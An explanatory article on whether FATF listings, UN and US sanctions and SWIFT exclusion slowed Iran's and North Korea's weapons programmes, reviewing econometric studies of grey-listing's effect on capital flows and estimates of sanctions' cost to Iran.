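# Did Financial Measures Slow the Iranian and North Korean Weapons Programmes? The Evidence, and What It Suggests for Controls on AI Compute

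## Financial measures, the two weapons programmes and what "slowed" can mean

Iran and North Korea have run nuclear and missile programmes for decades. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and has tested five more since. Iran enriches uranium and builds ballistic missiles but has never tested a nuclear weapon, and it says its nuclear work is civilian. Since the mid-2000s the United Nations Security Council, the United States, the European Union and many other governments have tried to hold both programmes back by making it harder for the two countries to keep bank accounts abroad, pay for goods and earn money from exports. Analysts still disagree about whether this slowed anything, partly because they use "slowed" to mean different things. People who work on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in these cases too, because some proposals would enforce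 AI rules by limiting access to compute, the specialised chips needed to train and run AI systems.

### The measures and who imposes them

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body, founded in 1989, that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. FATF assesses how well countries' laws and supervisors deal with illicit money, and it publishes two lists of countries that fall short, which it revises every February, June and October. It has no power to freeze accounts or fine banks.

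The grey list is the milder one. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) describes grey-listed countries as having promised to fix particular weaknesses by agreed dates and accepted closer monitoring in the meantime. Listing does not formally restrict transactions. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor Finanssivalvonta, banks should not cut off whole classes of customers because of it. The countries on the list are fairly ordinary. In 2026 FATF added Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Monaco and Bulgaria, among others. Neither Iran nor North Korea is on the list, so statistical findings about grey-listed countries should be applied to them with care.

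FATF's blacklist consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. For Myanmar, FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning that banks check customers linked to the country more closely and watch their transactions for anything unusual. For Iran and North Korea, it asks for countermeasures, its strictest step. *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), FATF's statement of 19 June, gives the details. Against North Korea, states should end correspondent relationships (the accounts banks hold with one another to make cross-border payments), close any branches or subsidiaries of North Korean banks, and limit business with North Korean persons.

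FATF asks for weaker measures against Iran than against North Korea, though both sets share a label. It asks states to refuse new Iranian branches and forbid new correspondent relationships, but only to review existing ones based on risk and to limit other dealings "on a risk basis". Iran's own financial intelligence centre draws the same contrast in a statement rebutting rumours about FATF, which appeared in Mehr News' *انتشار سومین بیانیه مرکز اطلاعات مالی در پاسخ به شایعات*. The centre said that the countermeasures on Iran restrict financial services, while those on North Korea cut them off completely, and that Iran could expect the North Korean treatment if it went on delaying.

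A FATF listing acquires legal force through national law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that regulated firms in Britain must apply enhanced due diligence to any customer "established" in a blacklisted country, and to relevant transactions in which either party is established there. A company is established in a country if it is incorporated or has its principal place of business there. A person must live there; being born there is not enough. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that in the United States, too, the binding duties come from domestic law and sanctions. The British definition shows a general limit of country lists. A trading company that a North Korean buyer sets up and runs in a third country may not count as established in North Korea, and a bank then has to notice the connection itself. FATF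 says North Korea usually relies on front companies, shell companies and opaque ownership.

United Nations targeted financial sanctions freeze the assets of named persons and entities and prohibit providing them with funds. The Security Council imposes them, and every member state is legally required to enforce them. They target the weapons programme itself by listing officials, state firms, trading companies and banks that the Council links to weapons work. The aim is to leave whoever buys the parts with no account to pay from. Their reach depends on the quality of the information used to compile the list.

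US secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who deal with a sanctioned country. The threat has weight because a bank that loses its correspondent accounts in New York can hardly do business in dollars. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) describes a current example, the campaign that the US Treasury launched on 24 August 2026. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) extended the threat to anyone operating in Iran's aviation, digital-asset, gold, shipping and technology sectors. This step widened the group that OFAC may list, wherever its members are, but did not itself freeze anyone's property. Four days later, another Treasury office proposed a rule to revoke Banque Misr UAE's access to correspondent accounts at US institutions. The same campaign targeted suppliers of the Iranian defence ministry's missile and nuclear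 research, so secondary sanctions can put pressure on a whole economy and a procurement network at once.

SWIFT is a cooperative based in Belgium that runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It does not hold money. A bank without access can still send instructions by other means, but this is slower and more expensive, and the bank needs a counterpart willing to act on them. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because European Union law required it to; it does not decide to punish countries itself.

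Bans on export income are the bluntest of the measures and the least direct, since they affect a weapons programme through the state budget. The Security Council has banned most of what North Korea used to sell abroad, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. For Iran the target is oil, and the United States and the European Union impose the ban, which relies heavily on secondary sanctions against buyers, shippers and their helpers. These sanctions now reach far down the supply chain. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that on 4 November OFAC listed a network of companies that had provided fraudulent ship registrations for tankers carrying Iranian oil.

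### A timeline to October 2026

The table lists the main steps for Iran. The 2015 nuclear deal is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran limited its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Snapback is the deal's procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions.

| Date | Measure on Iran |
|---|---|
| December 2006 | Security Council Resolution 1737 bans the supply of enrichment-related goods and freezes the assets of named people and firms |
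| February 2009 | FATF first calls for countermeasures |
| June–July 2010 | Resolution 1929 widens the UN measures; a US law threatens foreign banks that serve listed Iranian banks |
| December 2011–July 2012 | A US law targets foreign banks that deal with Iran's central bank; SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks listed by the EU; the EU stops buying Iranian oil |
| January–June 2016 | The 2015 nuclear deal takes effect and most nuclear-related sanctions end; Iran accepts a FATF action plan and FATF suspends countermeasures |
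| May–November 2018 | The United States leaves the deal and restores its secondary sanctions |
| October 2019 | FATF asks for closer supervision, reporting and auditing of Iran-related business |
| February 2020 | FATF restores full countermeasures |
| September 2025 | Snapback restores the UN sanctions |
| August 2026 | The US Treasury opens its new campaign of secondary sanctions |
| 30 October 2026 | FATF keeps countermeasures in force |

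The North Korean sequence has no period of relief.

| Date | Measure on North Korea |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | The US Treasury names Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern; the Macau authorities freeze about $25 million of North Korean money there |
| October 2006 | Resolution 1718, after the first nuclear test, brings asset freezes and a ban on weapons-related trade |
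| 2011 | FATF calls for countermeasures |
| March 2013 | Resolution 2094 tells states to block financial services and cash transfers that could help the programmes |
| March 2016 | Resolution 2270 orders an end to most banking ties and restricts coal and iron exports |
| March 2017 | SWIFT cuts off the last North Korean banks on its network |
| August–December 2017 | Three resolutions ban most exports and tell states to send North Korean workers home; the United States threatens secondary sanctions on foreign banks |
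| 2024 | Russia vetoes the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had documented evasion |
| 30 October 2026 | FATF keeps countermeasures in force |

In October 2026, FATF kept North Korea on its blacklist for the sixteenth year running, according to VOA's *Financial crime watchdog keeps North Korea on blacklist, urges countermeasures*. FATF has asked the world to isolate North Korean banks since 2011, yet it now warns that North Korea has "increased connectivity with the international financial system". Two days before the plenary's statement, the United States expanded its sanctions list to include people who help North Korean IT workers get jobs at American firms by fraud, according to OFAC's *North Korea Designations; Democratic Republic of the Congo-related Designations* (2026).

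FATF acknowledged in October that Iran had built a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets, and called this limited progress. Finanssivalvonta reports that Iranian law still does not adequately criminalise terrorist financing or establish targeted financial sanctions to FATF's standard, and that FATF considers Iran's reservations to the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing too broad. FATF will consider suspending countermeasures if Iran ratifies and implements both conventions properly.

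The six outstanding items in FATF's action plan for Iran deal with terrorist financing, customer checks, unlicensed money transfer, wire transfers and the conventions. None concerns uranium enrichment, although FATF cites the risk of proliferation financing and the Security Council's resolutions as grounds for keeping countermeasures on Iran. Iran could in principle complete the plan without slowing enrichment, or stop enriching and stay on the blacklist. A change in Iranian banking law would therefore be a success for FATF but weak evidence about whether the nuclear programme had slowed.

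### Enrichment, missiles and the usual yardsticks

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is either plutonium, made in a reactor, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share to a few per cent for power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Both countries use gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones can be drawn off nearer the centre. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a chain called a cascade, with each stage feeding the next.

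Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those seven would have to discard about 860 of the heavier atoms to reach 5 per cent, about 105 more to reach 20 per cent, and fewer than 30 more to reach 90 per cent. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work, which follows a similar pattern. For a plant that leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in its waste, reaching 5 per cent takes roughly seven tenths of the work needed for 90 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine tenths. A measure that slows a country while it is learning to run its first cascades can therefore cause a far longer delay than the same measure imposed once the country has a stock of enriched uranium.

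Analysts track fissile material because it is usually the hardest part of a bomb to make and because the stock limits the number of weapons. Inspectors can also weigh it where a government lets them in. Missile tests are the other common measure, because radars and satellites can detect and date launches, and the flight path gives a rough idea of range.

Both yardsticks have faults. A government may test a missile to send a message, or hold back a test during talks, so the number of launches partly reflects politics. A state can reduce its uranium stock by shipping material abroad under an agreement, without losing any ability to make more. North Korea's production is especially hard to measure because the country has had no international inspectors since 2009, and outsiders infer its output from satellite images and a few past visits.

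### From a closed account to a changed programme

For a financial measure to affect a weapons programme, a series of things has to happen:

1. The measure restricts access to banks, payments or export income.
2. The economy, or the network that buys parts for the programme, pays more or earns less.
3. The programme gets less money or equipment, or gets it later.
4. The leaders may change course.

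Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Much of the optimism about sanctions is misplaced at the move from the second step to the third, because governments choose who bears a loss. Suppose a state has an income of 100, spends 3 on its weapons programme and loses 10 to sanctions. If it cuts all spending in proportion, the programme falls to 2.7. If it protects the programme, that spending stays at 3 and everything else falls from 97 to 87. National income is 90 in both cases, so estimates of it can't be used to distinguish them. A government that sees the programme as its insurance against attack has good reason to protect it.

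The procurement route has a different weakness, because its effect depends on whether the programme needs to import the part. A refused payment, even for a trivial sum, can delay the programme by months if it is waiting for a specialised part that it cannot make at home, but the refusal causes almost no delay if the programme already holds spares or has learned to make the part.

The last step can also happen without the third. Leaders might bargain because the currency is collapsing and people are angry, while the centrifuges run as before. Supporters of pressure say roughly this happened before the 2015 deal, a claim that belongs with the evidence on negotiations.

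"Slowed" can mean any of three outcomes. *Higher cost* means that the state or its buyers paid more, or earned less, than they would have without the measure. *Delay* means that the programme reached a capability, such as a quantity of enriched uranium or a working long-range missile, later than it would have. A *changed decision* means that leaders accepted limits, gave up a line of work, or even sped up the programme because of the measure. A rich enough state can absorb a higher cost without delay, a programme can be delayed without its leaders changing course, and a negotiated limit can stop a programme that a shortage of money had never slowed.

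### The comparison nobody can observe

All three definitions depend on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. A programme that grows every year may still be well behind where it would have been, but people often skip this comparison and point only to the growth.

Suppose a country under sanctions adds 70 kilograms of some material a year, and after six years holds 420. Every annual report announces a record. Now suppose that without sanctions it would have added 100 kilograms a year. It would have reached 420 after 4.2 years, so the measures had cost it 1.8 years by that point. In general, if S is the stock, r the observed yearly rate and r₀ the rate without the measures, the delay is

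D = S/r − S/r₀.

Nobody measures r₀, the programme's rate without sanctions. A second analyst may believe that poor engineering would have held the country to 70 kilograms a year anyway, in which case the delay is zero. A third may think that the leaders built faster in response to the pressure and would otherwise have added only 50 kilograms a year. Reaching 420 kilograms would then have taken 8.4 years, which would mean the sanctions brought it forward by 2.4 years. All three analysts have the same data and differ only in their view of r₀, so an argument about whether sanctions worked should begin with the reasons for choosing a particular value.

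The effect of financial measures on these two countries' weapons programmes is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, the measures overlap. Between December 2011 and July 2012, Iran faced new US penalties on dealings with its central bank, the loss of SWIFT access and the European oil ban, and statistical methods can do little to separate the damage done by measures introduced so close together. Second, governments tighten sanctions when a programme advances. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, and the export bans of 2017 followed missile and nuclear tests. A simple correlation would therefore show sanctions and progress rising together, which could be mistaken for evidence that sanctions advance weapons programmes.

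The programmes also faced other constraints. States have controlled exports of nuclear equipment since long before the financial measures began. Saboteurs damaged Iranian centrifuges, the 2015 deal capped enrichment for a time, and North Korea closed its border in January 2020 because of the pandemic, which cut its trade independently of the sanctions.

Iran in late 2026 is an extreme case of how hard it is to isolate the effect of financial measures. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) describes a nearly nine-month war with the United States, an American naval blockade, the sanctions campaign, and mediation by Oman and Qatar, all under way on 17 November. The blockade and the oil sanctions reduce the same export income. A US official quoted in the article says economic pressure is "devastating" Iran, while a European official, briefed by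 his country's intelligence agency, says the military campaign has made the nuclear problem worse. Both could be right, but neither remark shows what the financial measures alone did to the nuclear programme. If Iran makes a concession next year, each party will explain it differently.

The basic observations have also become poorer. Iran has said it will not readmit nuclear inspectors while the war continues. On North Korea, FATF concedes that the end of the UN expert panel makes it harder to get reliable information on proliferation financing. So r in the formula above is also partly a guess for the most recent years.

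## Statistical studies of FATF listing and cross-border money

The effect of a financial measure is easier to estimate when it applies to many countries from different dates, because the other countries show roughly what would have happened without it. Of the financial measures used against Iran and North Korea, only FATF listing comes close to meeting this condition. FATF has put dozens of countries on its grey list at known dates and has since removed most of them. Economists have used those dates to estimate whether less money crosses a country's borders after it is listed. Their estimates range from no detectable effect to a loss on the scale of a financial crisis.

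Two problems affect all of this work. First, FATF picks countries with weak controls, and such countries may lose foreign money for other reasons. Second, many listings share a month, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other events at the time. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, dates 23 listings to February 2010 alone. One was Greece, which was then entering its debt crisis. Foreign money left Greece that year, but hardly because of FATF.

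The other problem is that banks that follow the FATF process can anticipate a listing and leave before it happens, in which case a comparison of the months just before and just after the listing will miss part of the effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the long process before a listing. Evaluators visit the country for about two weeks, and at least 27 weeks pass before FATF members discuss the report. A country that does badly then usually has a year to fix the worst faults.

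### Payments and bank lending

Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, counted the payments that customers sent across borders over SWIFT each month from 2004 to 2014. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, a grey-listed country received 7–10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world. The number it sent did not change consistently, and payments between two grey-listed countries did not fall. This pattern is consistent with foreign banks becoming warier, since an ordinary slump would probably have reduced payments in both directions. Because the study counted payments rather than their value, the missing payments could have been small remittances or large transfers.

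Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, used quarterly data for 2010–2015 from the Bank for International Settlements on what banks owe one another across borders. Listing was associated with a fall of about 15–16 per cent in these liabilities, compared with the median country's fall of about 10 per cent in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

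Two political scientists re-ran Morse's model in 2024 and traced the result to her sample. Her regression controlled for inflation, public debt, the money supply and several other variables, and the software dropped every country-quarter in which any of these figures was missing. That cut the sample from 3,288 observations to 656 and left only ten of the 47 listed countries. When they removed the controls but kept the same 656 observations, the estimate hardly changed. They then ran this simpler regression on all the countries with lending data, 47 listed and 88 never listed. The estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3 per cent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

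They also objected to the type of model. Morse's regression is close to two-way fixed effects, which compares each country with its own past and then subtracts the change common to all countries. Suppose inflows to a listed country fall from 10 to 7 per cent of GDP while inflows to unlisted countries fall from 8 to 7. The listed country has lost 3 points and the others 1, so the estimated effect is 2 points. This method removes the effect of a country's permanent weaknesses, which were there before the listing too, but not the effect of a weakness that got worse in the year of the listing. Anticipation also distorts the estimate. If banks had already cut the country's inflows from 10 to 9 per cent before the listing date, the estimate would be 1 point instead of 2.

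The method has another fault when FATF lists countries at different dates, because countries listed early become part of the comparison group for those listed later. If an early-listed country is still losing 2 points of inflows when FATF lists another, which also loses 2, the comparison gives an estimated effect of zero even though listing has hurt both.

The critics therefore used a newer estimator, which groups countries by listing date, compares each group only with countries that FATF never listed, and averages the results. They extended the data to cover 2000–2020 and found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

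This null result is weaker than it sounds. For quarterly bank liabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, which easily includes Morse's estimate. Many of the groups contained very few countries, and the estimator has to treat a country as permanently listed once it has been listed. The simpler regression on the full sample is stronger evidence against Morse's estimate, since its standard error implies a fall of at most about 6 per cent, but it has the timing fault that the critics point out. Morse's figure clearly depends on her ten countries. Whether the true effect is zero remains open, and the critics do not claim causal proof that it is.

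### Lasso and the 2021 estimate

Choosing controls is hard because many things move international capital, including US interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, perhaps with a delay or in combination. Kida and Paetzold ended up with 2,842 candidate variables for 81 countries over at most 72 quarters. An ordinary regression with that many variables would fit chance patterns in the data, and a researcher who picked a handful by hand could, even unintentionally, pick the ones that gave a striking result.

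Lasso is a regression that charges a price for complexity. It chooses coefficients β to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|,

where y is the capital flow and x the set of candidate variables. The first term is the usual squared error. The second grows with the size of every coefficient, so a variable that adds little to the fit ends up with a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ leaves fewer variables.

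Choosing controls only by how well they predict inflows can miss important ones, so the paper uses double selection. It uses lasso first to select the variables that best predict inflows, then to select those that best predict which countries FATF lists. Finally, it runs an ordinary regression of inflows on listing, with both sets as controls. Suppose a poor credit rating strongly predicts listing but only modestly predicts inflows. Selection on inflows alone might drop the rating, and the estimated effect of listing would then include losses that the rating explains.

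To allow for anticipation, Kida and Paetzold counted a country as "listed" from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. They found that total capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. The estimated fall was 4.8 per cent with a window of one quarter on either side and 8.2 per cent with four. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent. Unrecorded flows, which appear in the balance of payments as errors and omissions, rose slightly at the time of listing, so some of the money may have moved to informal channels.

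The 7.6 per cent estimate seems too high. By the paper's own comparison, only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries suffered a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. It would be surprising if a list that forbids nothing caused a larger fall than the crisis did in most of them. The February 2010 listings may partly explain the high estimate, because the window for them opens three quarters earlier, in the second quarter of 2009, when capital flows were still far from normal. The model controls for the crisis and for each calendar year, but these controls can't fully absorb a shock that changed from quarter to quarter and hit some countries much harder than others.

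Lasso can also select only from measured variables. The candidates include credit ratings and reserves but no direct measure of how well a country supervises its banks, which is what FATF judges.

### The 2026 estimates

Lagarda and Verastegui used capital flows for 86 countries, including 45 that had been on the grey list at some point, from 2000 to 2024, and a separate set of bank payment messages for 2010–2017. Their double-selection lasso estimate is a fall in capital inflows of 2.6 per cent of GDP, about a third of the 2021 figure. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Rich countries in the newer sample do not explain most of it either, because their double machine learning estimate for emerging and developing countries alone is 2.5 per cent. The time controls could matter, since the 2026 model has a separate one for every quarter and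 the 2021 model had one for every year.

Double machine learning follows the same logic as double selection but does not assume that a short list of variables with straight-line effects will do. The authors split the countries into five groups. For each group, they used data from the other four to train two random forests, which are averages of many decision trees. One forest predicted a country's inflows from its economic circumstances and the other predicted whether it would be near a listing. Subtracting the predictions leaves two surprises for each country and quarter, an inflow surprise ỹ and a listing surprise z̃. The estimated effect is

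δ = Σ z̃ỹ / Σ z̃².

The method measures whether inflows were unexpectedly low when a listing was unexpected. The forests predict each group of data after training on the others, which prevents them from memorising the answers. The estimated falls were 1.8 per cent of GDP for bank inflows and 2.3 per cent for capital inflows. The method adjusts for countries' weaknesses better than a linear model can, but only for weaknesses that are measured, and its event window again includes some of the anticipation of a listing.

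Regression discontinuity in time compares each listed country with itself, just before and just after FATF publishes its decision, rather than with a similar country. The study fitted one straight line to inflows in the four quarters before publication and another from the listing quarter onwards, giving the quarters nearest the listing most weight, and measured the gap between the lines at the listing date. A slow decline in the quality of a country's banks would change the slope of the lines but not open a gap between them. Any fall in inflows before publication would lower the first line, so the gap measures only the part of the response that came once the decision was published.

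Bank inflows dropped by 1.25 per cent of GDP at that point, and capital inflows by 1.43 per cent. With the cutoff moved to the first public announcement of a country's troubles, the drops were somewhat larger, at 1.55 and 1.60 per cent, so banks do seem to act partly in advance. Randomly reassigning the listing dates among FATF's other publication quarters 500 times produced gaps close to zero, which makes it unlikely that the FATF calendar alone explains the result. When countries left the list, inflows jumped back by 40–70 per cent of the earlier fall. The authors think the recovery was only partial because closing a correspondent account is quicker than opening a new one.

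The paper's main weakness is its coarse data. With nine quarterly observations around each listing, a sudden drop is hard to distinguish from a steep decline over a few weeks, and the estimates include the effects of anything else that went wrong in the same quarter. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 12,846 observations for capital inflows, but 86 countries over 100 quarters could supply at most 8,600. For the jump in bank outflows at listing, the text gives a rise of about 0.6 per cent, while the detailed tables give a fall of about 0.7 per cent. The machine-learning estimate for foreign-exchange inflows is a fall of 0.9 per cent with a standard error of 3.4, which is too imprecise to show an effect. The estimates for bank and capital inflows are steadier, so they deserve more weight.

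### What the estimates mean in dollars

Both papers express flows as a share of *quarterly* GDP. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the 2021 estimate of 7.55 per cent comes to about $1.9 billion per quarter. Applying it to annual GDP by mistake would give $7.55 billion per quarter, four times too much.

| Estimate for total capital inflows | Fall, % of quarterly GDP | Fall per quarter | Fall if it lasted four quarters |
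|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, lasso | 7.55 | $1.89 billion | $7.55 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, lasso | 2.57 | $0.64 billion | $2.57 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, double machine learning | 2.27 | $0.57 billion | $2.27 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, jump at publication | 1.43 | $0.36 billion | $1.43 billion |

The last column is a rough upper estimate, because the papers estimate averages over a few quarters or a jump at one date. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell sharply and then recovered in a V shape. The same country would regain about $0.21 billion of the $0.36 billion loss when it left the list.

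Lagarda and Verastegui also publish smaller "annual" effects, such as 0.59 per cent of GDP for capital inflows. They multiplied the quarterly effect by the share of GDP that arose in listed quarters, which was about 23 per cent across all the countries that FATF had ever listed. The result is the average effect on that group over a quarter of a century, including the quarters when countries were not listed. With the quarterly effect unchanged, a country that spent a whole year on the list would lose $2.57 billion of inflows in the example, not $0.59 billion.

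A fall in capital inflows also differs from a fall in income, because inflows are mostly loans and investments. A country that receives $2 billion less has less to spend and invest in the short term, but it owes foreigners less.

### Market enforcement or rational myth

Morse attributes her result to what she calls market enforcement. Bank staff use the list as a shortcut for judging the risk of dealing with a country, and they close accounts there or avoid opening new ones. Lagarda and Verastegui add a mechanical reason for a drop on the day of publication. Banks screen payments with software that rates countries by risk, and they typically update the ratings when FATF publishes its list. A person may then have to check a payment that would have gone through automatically the week before. The added cost and delay begin when the official statement is published, even if everybody expected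 the listing.

The political scientists who re-ran Morse's model doubt that the list has this much influence inside banks. They interviewed people who had worked in regulation, in large banks and in the firms that screen customers for banks, and found that FATF's lists were one source among very many. In earlier research, a compliance officer described a 35-page index of screening lists with twelve titles a page, or about 420 lists. The screening firms also sell detailed records on individual people and companies, which give a bank far more information about a customer than the listing of the customer's country does. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, has a standard questionnaire for checking other banks. Nine of its 107 questions mention FATF, but none is about the lists.

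Experiments have produced similar results. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent suspicious requests to providers of financial services around the world. Mentioning FATF's rules in a request that plainly broke them did not significantly change whether providers replied or followed the rules.

The critics call the lists a "rational myth", a term from the sociology of organisations for a procedure that people trust because it looks technical and rigorous, without checking whether it works. They argue that officials change their laws because they fear a listing will drive investors away, and that others see the new laws and conclude that the threat must be real. On this account, the lists influence governments through fear of a harm that mostly doesn't appear in the data.

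Lagarda and Verastegui reply that earlier studies missed the effect because they used annual figures or hand-picked controls. Critics can answer that in the 2026 paper, too, the estimate for bank inflows is insignificant when the model contains only country and quarter effects, and becomes significant as economic controls are added. Data for the controls have gaps, so adding a control can change which countries remain in the regression, which was the problem with Morse's result. Lagarda and Verastegui repeated their estimates on a common set of countries and quarters, and found a fall in bank inflows of 2.0 per cent instead of 2.1. This eases concern about differences between their data sources, but less so about countries whose statistics are too poor for them to be included in the common set.

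Still, the two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions. Suppose the country in the example owes foreign banks $20 billion. A shortfall of $0.57 billion in a quarter would be less than 3 per cent of that debt, even if all of it came from banks. The critics' preferred estimator, with its interval of about 30 per cent either way, could not have detected it. The evidence as a whole suggests that grey-listing modestly reduces recorded inflows, with an effect probably nearer the 2026 estimates than the 2021 one, and stronger in emerging economies than in rich ones.

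The myth argument also applies less well to the blacklist, because British law, for example, obliges banks to act on it.

### How far the findings carry over to Iran and North Korea

We can learn little about Iran and North Korea from these estimates, because the two countries are absent from most of the samples. Kida and Paetzold include neither; the "Korea" in their sample is South Korea. The critics of Morse left both out of their main estimates because both had been listed before the study period began, and reported that including them made no significant difference. Morse's ten listed countries were those with full economic statistics, so North Korea is almost certainly not among them.

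Lagarda and Verastegui's table of listings includes "Iran June 2016" and "Korea February 2010", the latter presumably North Korea. Only 45 of the jurisdictions in the table had enough data to enter the estimates, and it is unclear whether these two were among them. If Iran was, the model would have counted a relaxation as a new penalty, because FATF suspended countermeasures against Iran in June 2016. One miscoded country among 45 would not change the average much, but the error shows how badly Iran fits a framework built for ordinary grey-listed states.

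Those states differ from Iran and North Korea in ways that affect how much harm a listing does. A grey-listed government usually wants foreign capital and leaves the list after a few years. Lagarda and Verastegui found that listing reduced inflows by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in countries with open capital markets and by 1.9 per cent in relatively closed ones. North Korea has hardly any lawful capital inflow left to lose, so the effect there may be smaller. But countermeasures require far more of banks than a grey-listing does, so they might do much more damage to a well-connected economy than any of these estimates suggest.

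The studies also measure the wrong thing for judging the effect on weapons programmes. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their data can't separate lawful from unlawful money, and that a good part of the loss must fall on lawful business. Some of the missing money may have moved to cash couriers, informal transfer systems or cryptocurrency, which the data do not cover. A weapons programme might pay $200,000 for a specialised part. In a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is 0.0008 per cent of the total, too little for national statistics to show whether the payment went through. If the buyer used a company in a third country, the payment would not even appear in the figures for the country running the programme. A fall in total inflows is therefore evidence that listing restricts access to foreign finance, but it does not show that a weapons programme was affected.

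### Iran in 2016 and 2020

Iran looks at first like a natural test of FATF countermeasures. The countermeasures and US sanctions were lifted and reimposed on slightly different dates, so every combination of the two occurred at least once.

| Period | Main US secondary sanctions | FATF countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2016 | In force | In force |
| January–June 2016 | Mostly lifted | In force |
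| June 2016–May 2018 | Mostly lifted | Suspended |
| November 2018–February 2020 | Restored | Suspended |
| Since February 2020 | In force | In force |

In principle, an analyst could compare the first half of 2016 with the months after it, and 2019 with the rest of 2020, because in both cases US sanctions stayed roughly constant while FATF changed its policy.

The 2016 comparison fails because FATF suspended its countermeasures only five months after the nuclear deal took effect, when Iran was still reopening oil contracts and bank relationships. Any rise in payments in late 2016 could be a delayed result of the deal. A discontinuity study with four quarters on either side of June 2016 would include the signing of the deal, the end of most nuclear-related sanctions and the recovery of oil exports. The large European banks also did not return quickly after the suspension. US law still kept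 Iran out of ordinary dollar payments, and several of these banks had already paid heavy fines for breaking US sanctions. Their caution could mean that the countermeasures had never mattered much, or that US law hid the benefit of lifting them.

The 2020 comparison is worse. The change in February was the last step of a tightening that FATF had begun in October 2019. Iran reported its first Covid cases in the same week as FATF's decision, neighbouring states closed their borders, and the price of oil collapsed in March. No other country faced the same sanctions and epidemic without the FATF decision, so Iran has no suitable comparison.

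Even with perfect data, the effects of FATF countermeasures and US secondary sanctions would be hard to separate, because each depends on the other. FATF countermeasures can't drive away a bank that has already refused Iranian business for fear of losing its accounts in New York. Suppose 100 foreign banks would handle Iranian payments without restrictions, and US secondary sanctions drive away 95. If FATF then restores countermeasures and three of the remaining five leave, the measured effect is three banks. The same countermeasures might have driven away 40 if imposed in 2017, when the US sanctions were lifted.

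## Estimates of what sanctions cost Iran

FATF countermeasures, US secondary sanctions and the oil bans overlapped so much that economists who study Iran mostly estimate their combined cost, by estimating how large the economy would have been without any of them. For the years just before the 2015 deal, the main estimates of the loss range from a sixth to a fifth of national output. It is much less clear how much of that loss fell on the weapons programmes.

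### A synthetic Iran

No single country resembles Iran closely enough to show what would have happened without sanctions. The synthetic control method combines several. An analyst starts with a "donor pool" of countries that faced no comparable sanctions, and gives each a weight so that the weighted average tracks Iran as closely as possible before the sanctions began. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to one. Output in the synthetic Iran in year t is then

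Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ,

and the estimated loss is the gap between Ŷₜ and Iran's actual output.

Suppose that before the sanctions Iran's output rises from 100 to 106, while country A's rises from 100 to 104 and country B's from 100 to 109. A mix of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B also reaches 106. A few years into the sanctions, A is at 108 and B at 118, so the mix is at 112, which serves as the estimate of Iran's output without sanctions. If Iran has fallen to 93, the estimated loss is 19 out of 112, or 17 per cent. To check whether such a gap is unusual, analysts repeat the exercise for each comparison country, pretending that it came under sanctions in the same year. If many of them show gaps just as large, Iran's could be due to chance.

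*Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran* (Farzanegan and Batmanghelidj, 2023), a survey of this research, gives two conditions for trusting a synthetic control estimate. Sanctions must not have affected the economy before the chosen start date, and the donor countries must not have suffered sanctions or a similar shock, such as a revolution or a large war. Neither condition holds perfectly for Iran. It had been under some US sanctions since 1979, and firms could anticipate the heavier ones. Oil exporters in the donor pool may also have gained customers when Iran lost them, which would make the synthetic Iran too rich and the estimated loss too large.

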